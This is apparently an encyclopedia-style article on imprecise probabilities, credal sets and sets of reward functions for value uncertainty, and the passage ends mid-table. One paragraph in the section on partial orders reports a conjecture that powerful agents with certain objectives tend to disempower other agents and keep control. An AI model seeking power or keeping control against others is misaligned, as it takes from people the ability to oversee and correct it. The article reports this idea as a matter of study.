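# Imprecise Probabilities and Credal Sets for Value Uncertainty That Evidence Cannot Settle

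## Representing doubt about values with one probability or many

Imprecise probabilities represent uncertain belief with a set of probability distributions, where standard probability theory uses a single one. Statisticians, engineers, economists and philosophers use them when the available information seems too limited to justify exact numbers. The uncertainty is usually about facts, such as the weather or the colour of a ball in an urn, but it can also be about values. Someone who knows exactly what a policy would do may still not know how good the result would be, because they are undecided between two moral theories.

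A value hypothesis specifies how good every outcome is. Moral theories are value hypotheses, and so are candidate reward functions, which assign each state or action of an agent a number that represents how good it is. An agent who is unsure which value hypothesis is correct still has to act, and must represent this doubt before reasoning about it. The standard way is to use one probability distribution over the hypotheses. Critics of that approach would use many distributions at once, particularly where no evidence seems able to settle which hypothesis is correct.

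According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), unease about assigning exact numbers to beliefs goes back at least to the mid-nineteenth century, when George Boole denied that any numerical standard could capture the strength of an expectation. To use the entry's example, if a person's degree of belief that global temperatures will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080 ought to be 0.75, why not 0.75001? The question is at least as hard to answer for a degree of belief in a moral theory.

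### One distribution

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, where 0 means certainty that a claim is false and 1 means certainty that it is true. Mahtani's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes the classical Bayesian view, on which a rational agent has a credence in every claim the agent can entertain, and these credences obey the laws of probability. No credence is negative, the credence that either of two mutually exclusive claims is true equals the sum of the credences in each, and the credence that at least one of all the possibilities holds is 1. If exactly one of two value hypotheses A and B is correct, a credence of 0.6 in A therefore requires a credence of 0.4 in B. A single prior is one such assignment of credences to the value hypotheses, held before the evidence comes in.

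An agent acting on a single prior calculates each option's expected value by multiplying the option's value under each hypothesis by the agent's credence in that hypothesis, then adding the results. The best option has the highest total.

A small decision problem from Troffaes (2007), *Decision Making under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, illustrates the method. The original problem is about a coin toss; here, two value views, A and B, replace heads and tails. A might be the view that only human welfare counts, and B the view that the survival of other species counts for its own sake, but the arithmetic is the same for any pair. The example assumes that value is measured on the same scale under both views, so that a unit under A matters as much as a unit under B. This is a large assumption for real moral theories. The example also assumes that which view is correct does not depend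 on what the agent does.

| Option | Value under A | Value under B | Expected value at credence 0.28 in A | at 0.50 | at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.00 | 2.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 2.88 | 2.00 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.50 | 2.70 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 2.30 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | 1.90 | 2.78 |

Suppose that, after all the reflection they can manage, the agent finds reason to put their credence in A between 0.28 and 0.70 but no reason to prefer any number in that range. If p is the credence in A, option 1 has an expected value of 4p, option 2 of 4 − 4p and option 3 of 2 + p. Options 2 and 3 have equal expected value at p = 0.40, and options 1 and 3 at p = 0.667. Within the range, option 2 is therefore best below 0.40, option 3 between 0.40 and 0.667, and option 1 above 0.667. Options 4 and 5 are not best at any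 credence, and option 6 is best only above 0.75, which is outside the range.

If an agent has to name a single probability for A, that number therefore determines which option the agent takes. At 0.39 the agent takes option 2, which is worth nothing if A is correct, but at 0.41 the agent takes option 3, which is worth 3 if A is correct. Troffaes calls the choice of any particular number in the range "necessarily arbitrary" and concludes that maximising expected value is not an adequate standard of what is best in such a case. A defender of the single prior can fairly reply that, by the agent's own reckoning, the choice matters little near the crossing points, since at 0.39 the two options have expected values of 2.44 and 2.39. This reply does not hold across the whole range, because option 2 clearly has the highest expected value at 0.28, but at 0.70 its expected value is 1.20, against 2.80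 for option 1.

Appealing to symmetry does not remove the arbitrariness either. Equal credence in A and B gives A a probability of 0.50 and selects option 3. But if B comes in two variants that agree about all six options and differ on some other question, equal credence in the three resulting hypotheses gives A a probability of one third and selects option 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the recommendations of such even-handed methods can depend on seemingly arbitrary choices about how to describe the situation.

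A single prior also fixes how the agent learns. On learning evidence E, a Bayesian agent conditionalises, which means replacing the old credence in A with the old credence in A given E. This is the old credence in A and E together divided by the old credence in E. Suppose a trusted adviser endorses A, and the agent thinks this twice as likely if A is correct as if B is. The odds of A against B then double, so a credence of 0.50 in A rises to 0.667. This example leaves open whether questions of value often yield such evidence.

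### A set of distributions

The alternative is to represent an agent's beliefs with a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions. In the example, the set contains every distribution that assigns A a probability from 0.28 to 0.70 and B the remainder. Philosophers often picture the set as a committee in which each distribution is a member with exact opinions and the whole committee represents the agent. Mahtani states that whatever holds for all the members holds for the agent. Every member assigns A at least 0.28, so the agent's credence in A is at least 0.28. The members disagree about whether A is more likely than B, so the agent has no definite view on that question. This differs from thinking A and B equally likely, which would require every member to assign 0.50 to each.

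The members of the set carry no weights. If the agent assigned each member a probability and averaged them, the result would be a single distribution, and the decision would depend only on that average. For instance, weighting the range from 0.28 to 0.70 equally gives an average of 0.49, which leads the agent to choose option 3. Many authors require the set to be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. With two value hypotheses, a convex set is an unbroken range of probabilities. With more claims, the requirement is disputed, because two claims can be independent under each of two distributions but not under their average.

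Each option has a range of expected values. Its lower expectation is the smallest expected value that any member of the set gives it, and its upper expectation is the largest. Expected value is linear in the credence in A, so both occur at the ends of the credence range, and the table already lists them in the columns for 0.28 and 0.70. Option 1 runs from 1.12 to 2.80 and option 3 from 2.28 to 2.70, while option 5 stays at 2.35 whatever the credence. Troffaes points out that the model covers two extreme cases. If the set has only one member, the lower and upper expectations both equal the ordinary expected value. If the set is vacuous, meaning it contains every distribution, the lower expectation of an option is its worst payoff, which is 2 for option 3 and 0 for options 1 and 2.

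Replacing the set of probabilities with a range for each option loses information. Option 6 runs from 0.93 to 2.78, which overlaps almost entirely with the range for option 1, so the ranges alone don't show which option is better. Yet option 1 is better under every member of the set, because option 6 is better only when the credence in A exceeds 0.75, and no member's credence is that high. The options therefore have to be compared under each member before looking across the set.

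Ranges of credence have the same defect once there are more than two hypotheses. With a third view C, for example, every member of the set might give A exactly twice the credence of B, with A running from 0.2 to 0.6 and B from 0.1 to 0.3. The agent then definitely gives A more credence than B, but the ranges alone would also allow A at 0.2 and B at 0.3. For this reason the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the set itself as the representation of belief, and the lower and upper values only as summaries.

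Updating a credal set means dropping any member that gave the evidence zero probability and conditionalising each of the others on the evidence. When the adviser sides with A, the member at 0.28 moves to 0.44 and the member at 0.70 moves to 0.82. The range shifts upwards but narrows only slightly, from 0.42 to 0.39. It now excludes every credence at which option 2 is best and includes some at which option 6 is best.

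### What a set can stand for

The range from 0.28 to 0.70 can describe different situations. There may be a correct distribution that the agent does not know. Troffaes's coin naturally fits this case, since it has a definite chance of landing heads and the range describes what the gambler has learned about that chance. Or the agent may have an exact credence that nobody has been able to determine, since questionnaires, betting behaviour and introspection measure credences only roughly. Or the agent may know exactly what they believe and still have no exact credence, because nothing they know supports one.

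In *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, the philosopher Isaac Levi (1985) calls a credence imprecise when it is exact but poorly measured, and indeterminate when there is no exact credence to measure. If the credence is imprecise, the set of distributions lists rival hypotheses about which single distribution the agent has. If it is indeterminate, the agent may use any distribution in the set to compute expected values. The statistician Peter Walley likewise distinguished indeterminacy from ignorance of a correct probability. The name "imprecise probabilities" is nonetheless used for the whole field, including the cases that Levi would call indeterminate.

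Levi complained that strict Bayesians, who hold that a rational agent is committed to a single probability distribution, deflect criticism by conflating difficulty in measuring credences with having no single distribution. They readily grant that people cannot measure their credences to many decimal places, but this does not affect their claim about what rationality requires. Levi rejected that claim, arguing that even superhuman agents who make no errors of memory or calculation should sometimes have no single distribution, and may reach that position through a "very clear and cool judgment" that any exact number would be unwarranted.

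The distinction matters more for doubt about values. A coin has a chance of landing heads, but no process makes view A correct in some fraction of cases, so a true but unknown distribution over A and B would have to consist of something other than chances, perhaps the credences that the agent's reasons support. The set could also reflect poor measurement, since a person could have a settled credence of 0.45 in A and be unable to report it. In both cases, better information would replace the set with one distribution. The set describes the doubt itself only if the agent's credence is indeterminate.

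Some supporters of indeterminacy hold that rationality merely permits it. Others, such as James Joyce, hold that thin evidence requires it, and Elga (2010), who argues against indeterminacy altogether in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, quotes Walley to the same effect. For a coin, a natural proposal, which Mahtani discusses, is that the set of probabilities should cover all the chances that the evidence leaves open. Value views have no chances, so the limits of 0.28 and 0.70 would have to come from the agent's judgement, and a critic may find them as suspiciously exact as any single number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers the pragmatic answer that a model of belief should be only as complicated as its purpose requires.

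### Choices that no single distribution fits

Indeterminacy also affects which choices are reasonable. Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, considers two gambles on which of two states obtains. The first gains $55 in state one and loses $45 in state two, and the second reverses these payoffs. Refusing the first gamble makes sense only if one's credence in state one is 0.45 or less, and refusing the second only if it is 0.55 or more. An agent with a single distribution, even one they cannot identify, therefore should not be willing to refuse both gambles when each is offered alone. An agent whose credal set runs from 0 to 1 may refuse both, because each refusal is supported by some permissible distribution.

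The best-known case of this kind comes from Ellsberg's 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, which describes situations where many reasonable people, even on reflection, decline to choose as if they assigned probabilities to the outcomes. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random, and each of four bets pays one unit if it wins.

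| Bet | Wins if the ball is | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| II | blue | 0 | 2/3 |
| III | red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
| IV | blue or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Many people choose I over II, and many of them also choose IV over III. No single probability distribution makes both choices best. Preferring I to II requires a higher credence in red than in blue. Preferring IV to III requires a higher credence in blue or yellow than in red or yellow, and because yellow is on both sides, this means a higher credence in blue than in red. The pattern also conflicts with the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, by which an outcome that pays the same under both options should not affect the choice between them. Yellow pays the same under both options in each pair, so it should not affect either choice.

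The credal set for the urn fixes the probability of red at 1/3 and lets that of blue range from 0 to 2/3, with yellow taking the rest. An agent who ranks bets by their lower expectations chooses I over II and IV over III. Levi observes that an agent without this rule can also choose I on one occasion and IV on the other, because in each pair both bets are best according to some member of the set. He also denies that this agent violates the sure-thing principle, because someone who picks I need not prefer it to II.

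This defence works only if the agent's credence is indeterminate, a point the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Katie Steele. If the agent had one exact credence but could not identify it, the defence would require a single credence in the set that makes both choices best, and there is none.

It is less certain how strongly the urn example supports conclusions about rational belief. The pattern is robust among many experimental subjects but far from universal, and some experiments suggest that it is rarer than the literature usually assumes. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein explain it without credal sets. They argue that people suspect a stranger offering a bet can tilt the odds, so they avoid bets where that would be possible. This explanation would not apply to similar choices by an agent torn between two moral views, because that agent faces no such stranger.

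## Sets of priors compared with sets of reward functions

Ellsberg's subjects know what each prize is worth to them and lack only some of the probabilities. An agent can also know every probability and still be unable to rank the options, because they have not settled how much the outcomes matter. Levi (1982), in *Conflict and Social Agency*, treats a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais as such a case. An urn holds 1 red ball, 89 white balls and 10 blue balls. In the first situation, the agent chooses between $1 million for certain and a gamble that pays nothing on red, $1 million on white and $5 million on blue. In the second, the choice is between $1 million on red or blue and $5 million on blue alone.

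Allais reported that prudent people most often choose the certain $1 million in the first situation and the $5 million gamble in the second. No single utility function (a rule that assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent values it) makes both choices best. The first choice is best only if the gain from nothing to $1 million is worth more than ten times the gain from $1 million to $5 million, and the second only if it is worth less than ten times as much. Levi suggests that the agent has not settled this ratio and need not. Each choice is then best according to some utility function that the agent can accept, and the agent may pick between the options by a further test, such as comparing their worst outcomes.

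A credal set cannot represent this indecision, because the agent knows what is in the urn and so has a single probability distribution. Only the utility function varies. Either kind of set can represent doubt about values. In the example with views A and B, the agent could have a credal set in which the credence in A runs from 0.28 to 0.70, or a reward set that contains A and B without weights.

Sets of priors and sets of reward functions are easy to confuse because their mathematics is similar. Each prior in a credal set gives credences in A and B, and weighting the options' values under A and B by those credences produces a value function, so a credal set also yields a set of value functions. Credences in A from 0.28 to 0.70 yield a range of mixtures, and the vacuous set yields every mixture from pure A to pure B. But a credence is an estimate of how likely A is to be correct, so evidence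 can raise or lower it. A reward set has no credences to adjust, so evidence can only remove a member or leave it in.

### Several permissible evaluations

Levi developed his account of unsettled values in *Hard Choices* (1986). He starts from value commitments, which constrain how an agent may evaluate options. They include moral principles, professional obligations, political loyalties and aesthetic values, and they rarely leave only one permissible way to evaluate the options. In his example, Jones owes Smith money and accepts an obligation to repay it. The obligation ranks repaying by cash or cheque above not repaying, but it doesn't rank cash against cheque, even as equals.

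In the book's chapter *Choice and Foreknowledge*, Levi uses "value structure" for the set of all evaluations that an agent's commitments permit. He calls an option V-admissible if it is best according to at least one of these evaluations, and holds that a rational agent should choose only V-admissible options. If the value structure contains just views A and B, only options 6 and 2 of the six are V-admissible, because option 6 is best under A, with a value of 4.1, and option 2 is best under B, with a value of 4.

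A decision need not end a conflict between values. Jean-Paul Sartre described a young man torn between staying with his mother and joining the Free French forces, and claimed that the man resolves the conflict by choosing. Levi denies this in *Conflict and Social Agency*. The man can join the Free French forces without believing that this is best, all things considered, and his values may remain divided.

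Levi also denies that permissible probabilities and permissible evaluations are true or false. In *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, Levi (2006) argues that if an agent undecided between two distributions could regard each as a hypothesis that might be true, the agent could assign them probabilities. Averaging the distributions with those probabilities would leave a single distribution, and the agent would no longer be undecided. Levi extends the conclusion to value judgements. If he is right, it makes no sense to have a credence in A, and only a set without weights can represent the conflict.

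The argument shows that an agent who assigns weights has stopped suspending judgement about how to evaluate the options. It is less persuasive as an argument that A and B cannot be true. A moral realist, who believes there are facts about what is valuable, can accept the averaging as the right response to not knowing those facts. The choice between a credal set and a reward set therefore depends partly on whether value hypotheses can be correct.

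Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Value Relations* (2008) uses a set of permissible preference orderings for a different purpose. On his analysis, one thing is better than another if every permissible ordering ranks it higher. Two things are on a par if one permissible ordering ranks the first higher and another ranks the second higher. In a case from Carr's *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, a diner is torn between a Taiwanese and an Indian restaurant, and remains torn when the Taiwanese restaurant offers a $1 discount. An indifferent diner would have taken the discount. In Rabinowicz's terms, every permissible ordering ranks the discounted meal above the same meal at full price, but the orderings differ on whether either Taiwanese meal is better than the Indian one.

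Levi's value structure describes an agent in conflict, while Rabinowicz's orderings describe the things being compared. On Rabinowicz's account, a person can therefore have a settled preference between two things that are on a par, and someone with the opposite preference makes no mistake. So parity need not involve doubt about which ordering is correct.

Orderings also leave out how much better one option is than another. In the running example, the order of the six options from best to worst is 6, 1, 3, 5, 4, 2 under A and the reverse under B. If these are the only permissible orderings, every pair of options is on a par, and nothing distinguishes option 3 from option 5. The options' numerical values do distinguish them. A lottery that gives option 3 with probability 0.8 and option 2 with probability 0.2 is worth 2.4 under either view, which is more than the 2.35 of option 5, while no lottery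 over the other options is worth more than option 3 under both views. Levi prefers sets of utility functions to rankings because they allow these finer distinctions.

### Incomplete preferences in economics

Economists arrived at sets of utilities by dropping the completeness axiom of standard expected utility theory, which says that for any two lotteries, an agent prefers one or is indifferent. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, showed that a set of utility functions can represent the preferences of an agent who satisfies the other standard axioms, provided that the possible prizes form a compact metric space. Any finite list of prizes meets this condition. The agent weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. If two functions rank the lotteries in opposite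 orders, the agent neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them.

Dubra and colleagues also proved that the set is unique in a well-defined sense, although different sets can produce the same preferences. If one lottery is at least as good as another under both reward functions A and B, it is at least as good under every weighted mixture of them. The set {A, B} and the set of all mixtures therefore yield the same preferences between pairs of lotteries, but they can make different options best when there are more than two. Leonetti's *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) showed that an analogous characterisation fails when there are uncountably many possible prizes, which answered a question that Dubra and colleagues had left open.

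Preferences can also be incomplete because of unsettled beliefs. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2012) distinguishes indecisiveness in beliefs, represented by many priors, from indecisiveness in tastes, represented by one prior and many utilities. Ellsberg's urn fits the first description, and Levi's reading of Allais the second. *On the representation of incomplete preferences under uncertainty* (Riella, 2015) characterises agents who may have many priors and many utilities at once.

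The distinction is harder to draw when the doubt is about which value hypothesis is correct. An agent with a vacuous credal set over A and B has exactly the same preferences between options as an agent whose tastes are divided between A and B. Bets can help reveal beliefs about an urn because someone can draw a ball and pay the winner, but nobody can settle a bet on which moral view is correct. We cannot tell from the agent's preferences among the six options whether it doubts which view is true or accepts both as permissible.

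### Adding weighted mixtures

If the set contains every weighted mixture of A and B as well as A and B themselves, options 3 and 1 are permissible along with options 6 and 2, because each is best over some range of weights. Levi argues for including the mixtures. In his 2006 illustration, two leaders, George and Tony, must agree on a policy for the Iraq War. George ranks staying the course first and immediate withdrawal last, Tony ranks them the other way round, and both put phased withdrawal in the middle. Levi scores each leader's favourite 1 and least favourite 0. If the set contains only the two leaders' own evaluations, phased withdrawal is never permissible, even if both score it 0.99. If the set also contains every mixture, phased withdrawal is permissible when both leaders score it 0.5 or above, which Levi calls being second best, and impermissible when both score it below 0.5, which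 he calls being second worst. He considers this an attractive way to decide when a compromise is acceptable.

In a choice between options 6, 3 and 2, option 3 is second best in Levi's sense, scoring 0.73 under A and 0.53 under B. The middle option is excluded exactly when its two scores sum to less than 1, not, as Levi holds, exactly when it is second worst under both evaluations. It has its best chance when A and B are weighted equally, since each extreme option then scores 0.5 and the middle option scores the average of its two numbers. Replacing option 3 with option 4 gives scores of 0.12 and 0.77, which sum to 0.89, so option 4 is excluded although only one of its scores is below 0.5. Option 1 is admitted with 0.98 and 0.07. The mixtures can therefore admit an option that is close to the worst under one of the views, so they are a weaker guarantee of compromise than the Iraq example suggests.

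Levi's other argument is that rationality gives no reason to exclude an evaluation that preserves all the comparisons on which the original evaluations agree, including comparisons between lotteries. Every weighted mixture preserves them, and Levi thinks that including all the mixtures keeps an open mind. The forum post *A fungibility theorem* considers an agent who cares separately about several things, such as their family's welfare and the total welfare of all mammals, and makes a case for combining the corresponding functions into one. This idea has some geometric support, since any option that no lottery beats under every function is best under some weighted mixture. But the geometry does not determine which mixture the agent should use, so it supports Levi's full set at least as well as any single combination.

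One objection is that a mixture may be a view nobody holds. If A counts only human welfare and B counts only the survival of other species, a mixture sets a rate of exchange between the two that neither view contains. If exactly one of A and B is correct, every mixture of them is certainly incorrect. Levi can reply that permissible evaluations are neither true nor false, but anyone who thinks value hypotheses can be true or false cannot give this reply. They can still use mixtures to hedge between hypotheses, but then the weights are credences and the set is a credal set.

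Levi's appeal to an open mind is also weaker than it looks. An agent who finds only A and B acceptable would have to accept infinitely many further evaluations, which is a substantial demand. Levi himself rejects a more permissive rule of choice because minimal standards can be too weak. He concedes that the disagreement about convexity is very hard to settle.

### When beliefs and values both vary

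A more technical objection is that when two agents differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, no compromise formed by averaging can preserve all the preferences they share. Levi reports that Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish proved this in 1989.

Averaging two advisers' probabilities and values can reverse a preference they share. Suppose both rate outcomes from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and a project leads to a middling outcome if it works and to the worst outcome if it fails. The first adviser thinks the project is 80% likely to work but values the middling outcome at only 0.1, so the project's expected value is 0.08. The second thinks it is 20% likely to work and values the middling outcome at 0.7, so the project's expected value is 0.14. Both would rather have a lottery with a 15% chance of the best outcome and an 85% chance of the worst, which has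 an expected value of 0.15. Averaging their probabilities and values gives the project a 50% chance of an outcome worth 0.4, so its expected value becomes 0.20, more than the lottery's.

In *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* (1991), Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane let the value of a prize depend on the circumstances in which someone receives it. They found that, even with this flexibility, a compromise that respects all shared preferences exists only under very restrictive conditions.

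Levi accepts the mathematics but denies that it is an argument against convexity. He says the agent should combine each permissible probability distribution with each permissible utility function, so two advisers produce four evaluations. The project's expected value is 0.56 with the first adviser's probabilities and the second's utilities, and 0.02 with the opposite combination. The agent no longer has to prefer the lottery. Levi keeps the sets of probabilities and utilities convex, but gives up convexity for the resulting expected values. He argues that evidence should determine probabilities, and that a conflict of values is not evidence. Seidenfeld and his co-authors start from evaluations of whole options and do not separate beliefs from values in this way.

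The example somewhat favours Levi. The advisers agree about the lottery only because one thinks the project's outcome nearly worthless and the other thinks the project will probably fail. It is hard to see why their agreement should bind an agent who shares neither combination of opinions. But if the agent may disregard a shared preference for this reason, Levi's argument from shared preferences is weaker, since he can apply it only where the probabilities or the values are shared. The running example meets this condition, because the agent knows what every option leads to and only the values are in doubt. An agent who was also unsure about the consequences would face the problem of shared preferences that rest on different probabilities and different values.

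### The problem of a common scale

In the example so far, a unit of value under A matters as much as a unit under B. Dropping this assumption affects credal sets and reward sets differently. The table shows the effect of multiplying every value under A by 10.

| Representation | Options best for some member | The same, with A's values multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Single prior, credence 0.50 in A | 3 | 6 |
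| Credal set, credence in A from 0.28 to 0.70 | 1, 2, 3 | 6 |
| Reward set containing only A and B | 2, 6 | 2, 6 |
| All weighted mixtures of A and B | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 1, 2, 3, 6 |

The reward set gives the same answer because multiplying a function by 10 does not change which option it ranks first. For the other rows, a mixture with weight w on the enlarged version of A ranks the options exactly as a mixture of the original views with weight 10w/(1 + 9w) on A does. Weights of 0.28 and 0.70 are therefore equivalent to original weights of 0.80 and 0.96. Option 6 is best above 0.75, so it is best in both cases. As w goes from 0 to 1, so does the adjusted weight, and the full set of mixtures therefore contains the same rankings as before.

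This matters mainly because the scale of each moral theory may be unknown, for a reason Carr describes. The zero point and unit of a utility function are usually arbitrary, like those of a temperature scale, so a theory fixes the ratios between differences in value but not the absolute size of those differences. If happiness is the only value in one theory and virtue is the only value in another, neither theory contains a rate of exchange between the two, and averaging the theories' utilities may make no more sense than averaging inches with degrees Celsius.

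*The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* surveys several proposed solutions. Jacob Ross looks for two possibilities whose difference in value is not in dispute between the theories, and uses that difference as a common unit. William MacAskill suggests that value, like electric charge, has an absolute magnitude regardless of the units used to measure it. Ted Lockhart makes the difference in value between the best and worst available options the same under every theory. Carr thinks that all the proposals face objections, some significant, but is optimistic that the problem can be solved.

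In the example, the options span 4.1 units under A and 4.3 under B, so Lockhart's proposal to equalise the spans barely changes the original verdicts. It also fully cancels the multiplication by 10. But the result depends on which options are available. Adding a seventh option worth 0 under A and −36 under B, which no agent would choose, raises the span under B to 40. Equalising the spans then shrinks every difference under B, and option 6 becomes the only best option at every credence from 0.28 to 0.70.

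An agent could instead treat the exchange rate as unsettled and include several rates in the set. Even modest doubt about the rate can matter, because at a credence of 0.70 in A, option 6 becomes best once a unit under A counts for more than about 1.29 units under B. The full set of mixtures avoids the problem by allowing every rate, but it also discards the agent's beliefs about how plausible the views are. An agent with a credence of 0.99 in A could still choose option 2, whose expected value on the original scale would be 0.04, against 4.06 for option 6. Carr raises the same objection to pooling the evaluations of all the theories that an agent considers possible, since any option that was best under a merely possible theory would then be permissible. A reward set therefore best suits an agent who has no view about how plausible its members are.

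A further difficulty arises when the theories themselves are imprecise. Carr doubts that a credible theory could rank outcomes without indicating the distances between them, because a mere ranking cannot represent bombing a school as much worse than giving a charity $4,999 instead of $5,000. A theory might still leave many comparisons open, and Carr represents such a theory with a set of value functions. An agent unsure between two imprecise theories must decide how to pair the functions of one with those of the other. In Carr's example, the agent has equal credence in two theories with two functions each, and nothing about the theories seems to favour either of the two possible pairings. Under one pairing, the first of two acts has expected values of 4.5 and 0, and the second has 1 and 2, so each act is best under some pair of functions. Under the other pairing, the first act has 2.5 and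 2, and the second has 1.5 both times, so the second act is never best.

Carr considers including all four pairs, which resembles Levi's way of combining probabilities with utilities and has a similar drawback. Suppose two theories agree about the value of self-realisation, and one of them also counts happiness. That theory should value a happy, self-realised life more highly than the other does, however their shared imprecise judgements about self-realisation are made exact. But if the set includes every pair, some pairs combine a low valuation of self-realisation from the theory that counts happiness with a high valuation from the other, so the comparison is no longer definite.

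### Partial orders and probabilities over orders

Ranking outcomes without measuring how much better one is than another avoids the problem of scale. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) compares two ways to build uncertainty into such rankings, for AI systems that make high-stakes decisions about human lives. A partial order lets two outcomes be incomparable, as a set of permissible orderings does. A probability distribution over complete orders assigns a probability to the claim that one outcome is better than another, as a single prior does. Eckersley's distribution allows for a correct ordering that nobody could ever know.

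Eckersley starts from a family of impossibility theorems in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes that contain different people or different numbers of people. Gustaf Arrhenius proved that several conditions, each of which seems hard to give up, cannot all hold in one complete ranking. One condition is that some population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living. Together the conditions produce a cycle, in which each population must be at least as good as the one before and the last comparison contradicts the rest. Eckersley proposes treating these theorems as evidence that the ranking is uncertain.

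He proves that a partial order must leave at least two comparisons in the cycle open. If only one were open, the others would form a chain, and transitivity would settle it. For distributions, he proves that in a cycle of n steps, at least one condition must have a probability of at least 1/n of being violated. Every complete order violates at least one condition, so the probabilities of violation must sum to at least 1. In a cycle of four steps, for example, some condition has at least a 25% chance of being violated. These results set lower limits on uncertainty but don't show which conditions to doubt.

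Eckersley considers distributions the more flexible guide to action. When a partial order leaves two options incomparable, a system might do nothing, choose at random, ask a human or look for a clearly better option, but he considers none of these ideal. With a distribution, the system could choose the option most likely to be best if it leads the runner-up by a set margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. This flexibility depends on having probabilities, so it doesn't help an agent who has no grounds for assigning them.

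It also has a drawback, which the running example shows. With a credence of 0.60 in A and 0.40 in B, option 6 has a 60% chance of being best and option 2 a 40% chance. Option 3 has no chance, because it comes first under neither view. But on the original scale its expected value is 2.60, against 2.34 for option 6 and 1.60 for option 2. A rule based only on which option is most likely to be best will never choose a compromise that is second or third on every ranking, however close it comes to the best option on each.

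Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents with objectives that are open-ended and certain will almost always try to disempower other agents, and that agents with uncertain objectives will do so only when others threaten a wide range of objectives. He doesn't prove either claim. His theorems establish how much uncertainty a consistent ranking requires, but an agent could have that much uncertainty about populations and still be quite certain that it should keep control.

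## What evidence can and cannot change

Eckersley allowed for a correct ranking of outcomes that nobody could ever know. More evidence usually reduces uncertainty, but no obtainable evidence would reduce some uncertainty between value hypotheses, which is called unresolvable value uncertainty. It holds between hypotheses A and B when they have equal likelihoods whatever the agent observes, meaning that any evidence the agent could obtain is exactly as probable if A is correct as if B is correct.

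Some doubts look unresolvable only because the agent has little data. In the first example, an adviser was twice as likely to endorse A if A was correct, and one endorsement barely narrowed the credal range of 0.28 to 0.70. Ten independent advisers of the same quality, all endorsing A, would multiply the odds of A against B by 1,024 and lift the whole range above 0.997. But if the advisers endorse A only because they grew up with it, and would do so whichever view were correct, a thousand endorsements would leave the range unchanged.

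A question may also have no determinate answer. If Levi is right that permissible evaluations are neither true nor false, it makes no sense to ask how likely the evidence is if A is correct, so evidence cannot favour A over B. Someone torn between A and B may still come to care more about one, but that would be a change in their values rather than a discovery. In practice, it is hard to tell whether a question has no answer or has one that evidence cannot reveal, because in both cases the doubt persists however much the agent observes.

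People can change their minds about values without new evidence. Vallinder (2018), in *Bayesian Variations*, argues that a Bayesian account of moral reasoning must also allow for awareness growth, in which an agent considers a claim for the first time. Rationality constrains the agent's credences much less tightly after awareness growth than after ordinary learning. A new argument could therefore change the agent's relative credences in A and B even if no observation could.

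### The fixed ratio

By Bayes' rule, the credence in A after evidence E is P(E | A) × P(A) / P(E), and the credence in B is P(E | B) × P(B) / P(E). Dividing one by the other removes P(E):

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(E | A) / P(E | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

If the likelihoods are equal, the fraction in the first brackets is 1, so the evidence doesn't change the ratio of A to B. The new credences are the starting point for the next piece of evidence, so the ratio stays the same as long as the likelihoods are equal for each new piece.

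Suppose an agent has credences of 0.2 in A, 0.3 in B and 0.5 in a third reward function, C. Evidence then rules out C but is equally likely under A and B. The credences become 0.4 in A and 0.6 in B. The agent now thinks B is more likely than not, but it favors B over A only because of its prior.

This can determine what the agent does. At a credence of 0.40 in A, options 2 and 3 of the running example are tied. An agent who had started with 0.19 in A and 0.31 in B would end at 0.38 in A and take option 2, while one who had started with 0.21 and 0.29 would end at 0.42 and take option 3. If A and B have equal likelihoods on all obtainable evidence, neither agent will observe anything that counts against their choice.

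A credal set can leave the ratio of A to B open. Suppose every member gives C a credence of 0.5, but the members' ratios of A to B range from 1:4 to 4:1. Credence in A then ranges from 0.1 to 0.4. Once the evidence has ruled out C, it ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, and nothing else the agent observes changes that range. Options 1, 2, 3 and 6 are each best for some credence in this range.

### Feasible sets in reward learning

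Reward learning tries to infer a reward function from people's behaviour or stated preferences. When the data are demonstrations of behaviour, this is called inverse reinforcement learning. Economists have long worked on a similar problem. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both literatures and conclude that they share a basic difficulty, because many reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

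*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) treats each piece of feedback as a constraint on the reward function. If the learner assumes that a demonstrator behaved optimally, the demonstration excludes every reward function under which some other behaviour would have earned more. A comparison between two courses of action excludes every function that gives the rejected one a higher total reward. The feasible set contains the reward functions that satisfy all the constraints, and these fit the feedback equally well.

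For example, suppose someone values the six options by a weighted mixture of A and B, and an observer who knows this wants to find w, the weight on A.

| Feedback | What it requires | Weights on A that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers option 3 to option 5 | 2 + w ≥ 2.35 | 0.35 to 1 |
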